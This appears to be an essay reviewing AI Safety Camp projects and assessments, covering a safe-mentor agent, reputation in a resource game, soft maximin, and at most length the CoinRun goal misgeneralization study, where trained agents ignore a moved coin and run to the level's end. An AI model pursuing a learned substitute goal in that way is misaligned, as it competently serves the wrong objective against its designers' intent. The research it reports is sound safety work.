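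Jamie Bernardi, David Reber, Magdalena Wache, Peter Barnett and Max Clarke built an agent that asks a safe mentor for help when it is unsure. Michael Cohen, who advised them, had co-designed such an agent before, but it needed too much computation in all but very simple environments. The team's version needs less computation. It keeps a range of estimates for how well each action will turn out and acts on a pessimistic one. In a small grid world with cliffs around the edge, the agent gradually stopped asking for help, did better than a mentor that moved randomly but safely, and never fell off. The team left harder tasks, such as balancing a pole, for after the camp.

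The common-pool-resources team spent months building its own environment, in which ten agents gather apples and can fire a beam that disables a rival for 25 time steps. Apples are more likely to grow back if other apples are nearby, so greedy agents soon strip the field for everyone. The team gave each agent a visible reputation, which fell when the agent took an apple or hit a rival and rose when it passed an apple without taking it. They hoped the agents would learn to fire at the greedy ones.

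Dougherty and colleagues found that reputation slightly reduced firing but had a negligible effect on total reward, equality and how long the apples lasted. Allowing agents to fire raised total reward, although the researchers had assumed that violence would go with lower rewards. They suspect that the agents behaved too much alike to learn whom to trust.

Dougherty and colleagues published their retrospective on 27 September 2021, almost four months after the camp. It corrects their June summary, in which they gave no results but stated that a reputation system "can incentivize agents to harvest resources more sustainably". The abstract still makes much the same claim, so readers don't learn that the experiment failed until they reach the results.

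Ben Smith, Robert Klassert and Roland Pihlakas had more success with agents that have several conflicting goals. If an agent adds up its scores on each goal, a large gain on one can outweigh a disaster on another. Another approach is to satisfy one goal up to a threshold before considering the next. The team's "soft maximin" methods fall between these two approaches by giving extra weight to whichever goal is going badly. One version beat the threshold method in a toy environment called BreakableBottles.

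The team kept working together after the camp. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas wrote up the work for a workshop in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (2021). The journal version, *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (2022), appeared in *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* more than eighteen months after the camp. In a forum post about the approach, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert thank the organisers for connecting the team and "incubating this project from its inception". This is good evidence that strangers who met on video calls could form a lasting collaboration.

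### The agent that ran past the coin

The strongest result came from Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Lauro Langosco as an outside collaborator. They released a first version in May 2021, and the work appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

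The reward was correct, since the agent earned points only for getting the coin. But in training, going right earned just as many points as going for the coin and was apparently easier to learn. The team called this an "objective robustness failure" and later "goal misgeneralization", meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. They argue that this could be worse than ordinary incompetence, because a capable agent can do more damage than one that gets stuck.

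An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the difference.

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent had learned instead. To check whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, they made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times. The "critic", the part of the system that estimates how much reward is coming, had learned a different wrong goal from the part that chose the agent's moves. It gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values.

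Similar failures appeared in other games. A mouse trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a third game, an agent rewarded for opening chests collected far more keys than it needed.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduces the main result and finds that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level is enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Rohin Shah, who led that work, had also advised the camp's team and suggested the name, so the replication was separate but not fully independent.

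The final paper also includes a formal definition, which David Krueger proposed after joining the project. It compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward R, and the other is that it is a "device" d following a fixed policy:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here η is how plausible each reward or policy was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment but p_agt(τ) is greater on average than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck. Langosco and colleagues admit that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

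It is unclear how much credit the camp deserves for the paper. The camp helped to fund it, and the paper thanks the organisers for bringing its authors together. Sharkey, who was on the feature-visualisation team, thought of the CoinRun demonstration, so working online didn't stop teams from mixing. But Koch and Langosco had come up with the general idea independently of each other, which suggests that somebody might soon have done the work without the camp. Krueger and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind joined only after the first version.

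These were small networks playing arcade games, and researchers have since asked harder questions about the same failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) extends the remedy by choosing training levels in which the true goal and its substitute require different behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek one object in a maze and then, in many cases, another. They found that early goals could survive later training, and developed a way to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. They consider this pressing because companies train frontier AI systems in several stages. Shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes, the reverse of the camp team's result with the yellow gem. Which wrong goal an agent learns therefore seems to depend on the details of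 the setup.

The idea is now a standard part of discussions of AI risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists it among the properties relevant to people losing control of AI. Its importance in large systems is less certain. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) found little evidence that it was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI at the time.

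### Comparing the editions by their output

The organisers keep a public list of what came out of each camp and ask people to add to it. The list goes up to AISC9.

| Edition | Format | Entries | Entries classed as papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | Retreat | 3 | 1 |
| AISC2 | Retreat | 9 | 2 |
| AISC3 | Retreat | 4 | 1 |
| AISC4 | Ten days online | 5 | 0 |
| AISC5 | Months online | 8 | 1 |
| AISC6 | Months online | 17 | 1 |
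| AISC7 | Retreat | 2 | 1 |
| AISC8 | Months online | 14 | 2 |
| AISC9 | Months online | 22 | 6 |

An entry can be almost anything, so the online editions' large apparent lead may be misleading. One of AISC5's eight entries is a video by the YouTuber Robert Miles about the CoinRun experiment. Four of AISC6's entries are posts by a single team, while two posts by the CoinRun team share one entry. AISC9's list includes one paper twice and five entries for work that was wholly or partly still to come.

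Some work is also listed under the wrong edition. The soft-maximin paper is listed under AISC7, although the journal accepted it six days before that retreat began. A program for extracting human preferences is listed under AISC5, but its five authors did the project at AISC4. The modularity and feature-visualisation teams from AISC5 don't appear, perhaps because they published nothing or because nobody added their work.

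If the soft-maximin paper is counted under AISC5, the three early retreats produced four papers and the first three online editions produced three. That is too close to favour either format, especially as the retreats have had longer to produce papers. The best work from both formats took longer to finish than the ten days in Gran Canaria or the four months on Zoom. Four participants in AISC1 began a paper on reinforcement learning in 2018, published it in 2020 and had it accepted for a spotlight presentation at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in 2021.

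The list contains one encouraging case of conceptual work online. An AISC4 team studied what it means for a system to pursue goals, and three of its four members kept working together after the camp. But Ellen notes beside the entry that one of them, Adam Shimi, was already working on the subject and would probably have written roughly as much without the camp.

### Counting new researchers

Holton and Yagudin's assessment, which their firm, Arb Research, published in January 2024, focuses on how many participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so. They looked up the careers of 101 people from AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had done so afterwards, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. They then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field,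 which left eight people, or 7.9% of the sample, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

"Plausibly" matters because the camp may not have caused the changes that followed it. People who apply to an AI safety programme are already interested in AI safety. The number is also small. Even if all eight cases are correct, sampling error would allow a true rate of about 4% to 15%. Holton and Yagudin estimate 5–10% for future camps run in the same way, with 70% confidence.

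Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from every edition and received 24 replies. Four people thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight more called it a nudge in a direction they were already going. Satisfied or angry people are more likely to answer, so Holton and Yagudin also calculated the share of participants for whom the camp was pivotal by assuming it was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply, which gives 1.6%. Fourteen of 20 respondents had mentioned their camp work in later applications, and the median respondent had since been in touch with five people from the camp. These answers combine retreats and online editions, so they can't show which was better for making connections.

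Holton expected almost no real career changes and was surprised by how many he found. The eight he identified include Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, and Alex Mallen, who went to EleutherAI. Both organisations do AI safety research. In a comment on the assessment, a participant using the name jacquesthibs describes a similar path. Having just left his job, he spent four months on his camp project and met people at EleutherAI through his mentors. He then attended MATS and became an independent researcher.

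The assessment's best-known figure is a cost of $12,000–30,000 per new researcher. It does not come from what AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6 spent. Holton and Yagudin took the organisers' later budget proposals, which ranged from $60,000 to $300,000 a year, assumed 100 participants a year and applied their 5–10% rate:

- $60,000 and ten new researchers gives $6,000 each.
- $60,000 and five new researchers gives $12,000 each.
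- $300,000 and ten new researchers gives $30,000 each.
- $300,000 and five new researchers gives $60,000 each.

The published forecast for future camps uses the middle two of the four results as its range. The highest result is ten times the lowest.

The Toronto grant and the two grants from 2021 total $149,000. If they had paid for all three online editions and nothing else, the cost would have been about $18,600 for each of the eight researchers. This rough estimate is within the published range, but partly by luck, since some of the money may have gone to the AISC7 retreat and AISC6 may have had other funding.

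Holton and Yagudin compare their range with the $53,000 a year that the Long-Term Future Fund typically paid people to improve their skills. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to a related comparison, between creating a new researcher and funding an existing one, because a field can't have one without the other. He thought good training and mentorship were scarcer than money. He also pointed out that the assessment leaves out the camp's value in helping people learn to lead research. Holton accepted that programmes for people at different career stages are hard to compare.

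The organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research for $10,000. The firm's directors, Yagudin and Leech, are former participants with friends in the community, and they and the organisers commented on a draft. Holton, who did the main work, had no connection with the camp. Ellen himself advised readers to treat the results with caution. The count of eight doesn't look inflated, since Holton and Yagudin excluded 13 of their 21 candidates. But leaving the worst case out of the headline cost was generous to the client.

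Jan Kulveit, who took part in AISC2, argued that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be evaluated as one thing. Holton replied that this was why he put more trust in the tracking data, which covered only online editions with a more consistent format.

That only partly answers Kulveit, since the three online editions still differed in length and in who chose the topics, and Holton and Yagudin don't say how many of the eight came from each edition. Because they left out the retreats, they also can't compare the two formats. Even if 7.9% of online participants changed career, the rate at the retreats could have been 3% or 20%.

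### Whether the research was any good

In the discussion under the organisers' 2024 funding appeal, a commenter whom Linsefors addresses as Thomas argued that a few people produce most of the value in research, so an evaluator should add up the value of the work. Counting researchers treats a brilliant one and a mediocre one as equal. Among the papers the organisers had listed, he found only two from 2022 or later, the soft-maximin paper in what he considered a second-tier journal and another paper at a workshop. He had apparently counted the CoinRun paper as a product of 2021.

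Ellen answered that the camp exists to let people on the edge of the field learn by doing and test their fit. The organisers don't push teams towards selective journals or conferences, and he thought most groundbreaking AI safety research had first appeared elsewhere. He asked critics to include forum posts and to read some. Linsefors added that the listed papers were only the direct products of camp projects, not everything alumni had published since. Thomas replied that peer review is at least a basic check that work is new and clearly explained.

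Ellen is right that a beginner's first project is a poor measure of a programme for beginners, but that doesn't justify relying on the researcher count, because the quality of those people's later work matters whatever the camp was for. Holton and Yagudin agree that quality matters but leave assessing it for future work. Their method could also miss the people behind the camp's best research, because it would not have counted anyone with earlier research experience among the eight. Langosco, Sharkey and Pfau all had university affiliations by the time the CoinRun paper appeared at ICML.

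Ellen wrote that he would be concerned if later editions had produced relatively fewer papers, grants and jobs. The early online editions look slightly worse than the retreats on papers, with three against four, and AISC6 was about twice the size of AISC1. But one more paper would change that comparison, and nobody has published the grants and jobs by edition.

Thomas also judged one AISC8 post on a subject he knew. He thought it somewhat weaker than a post of his own that had taken nine person-weeks, and guessed that the camp's team had spent 24 person-weeks on theirs. A team member estimated 12 to 15, with each person working about ten hours a week, and said the team were beginners who spent much of that time learning. The member had also found part-time research difficult and thought critics should allow for that when judging the camp's output.
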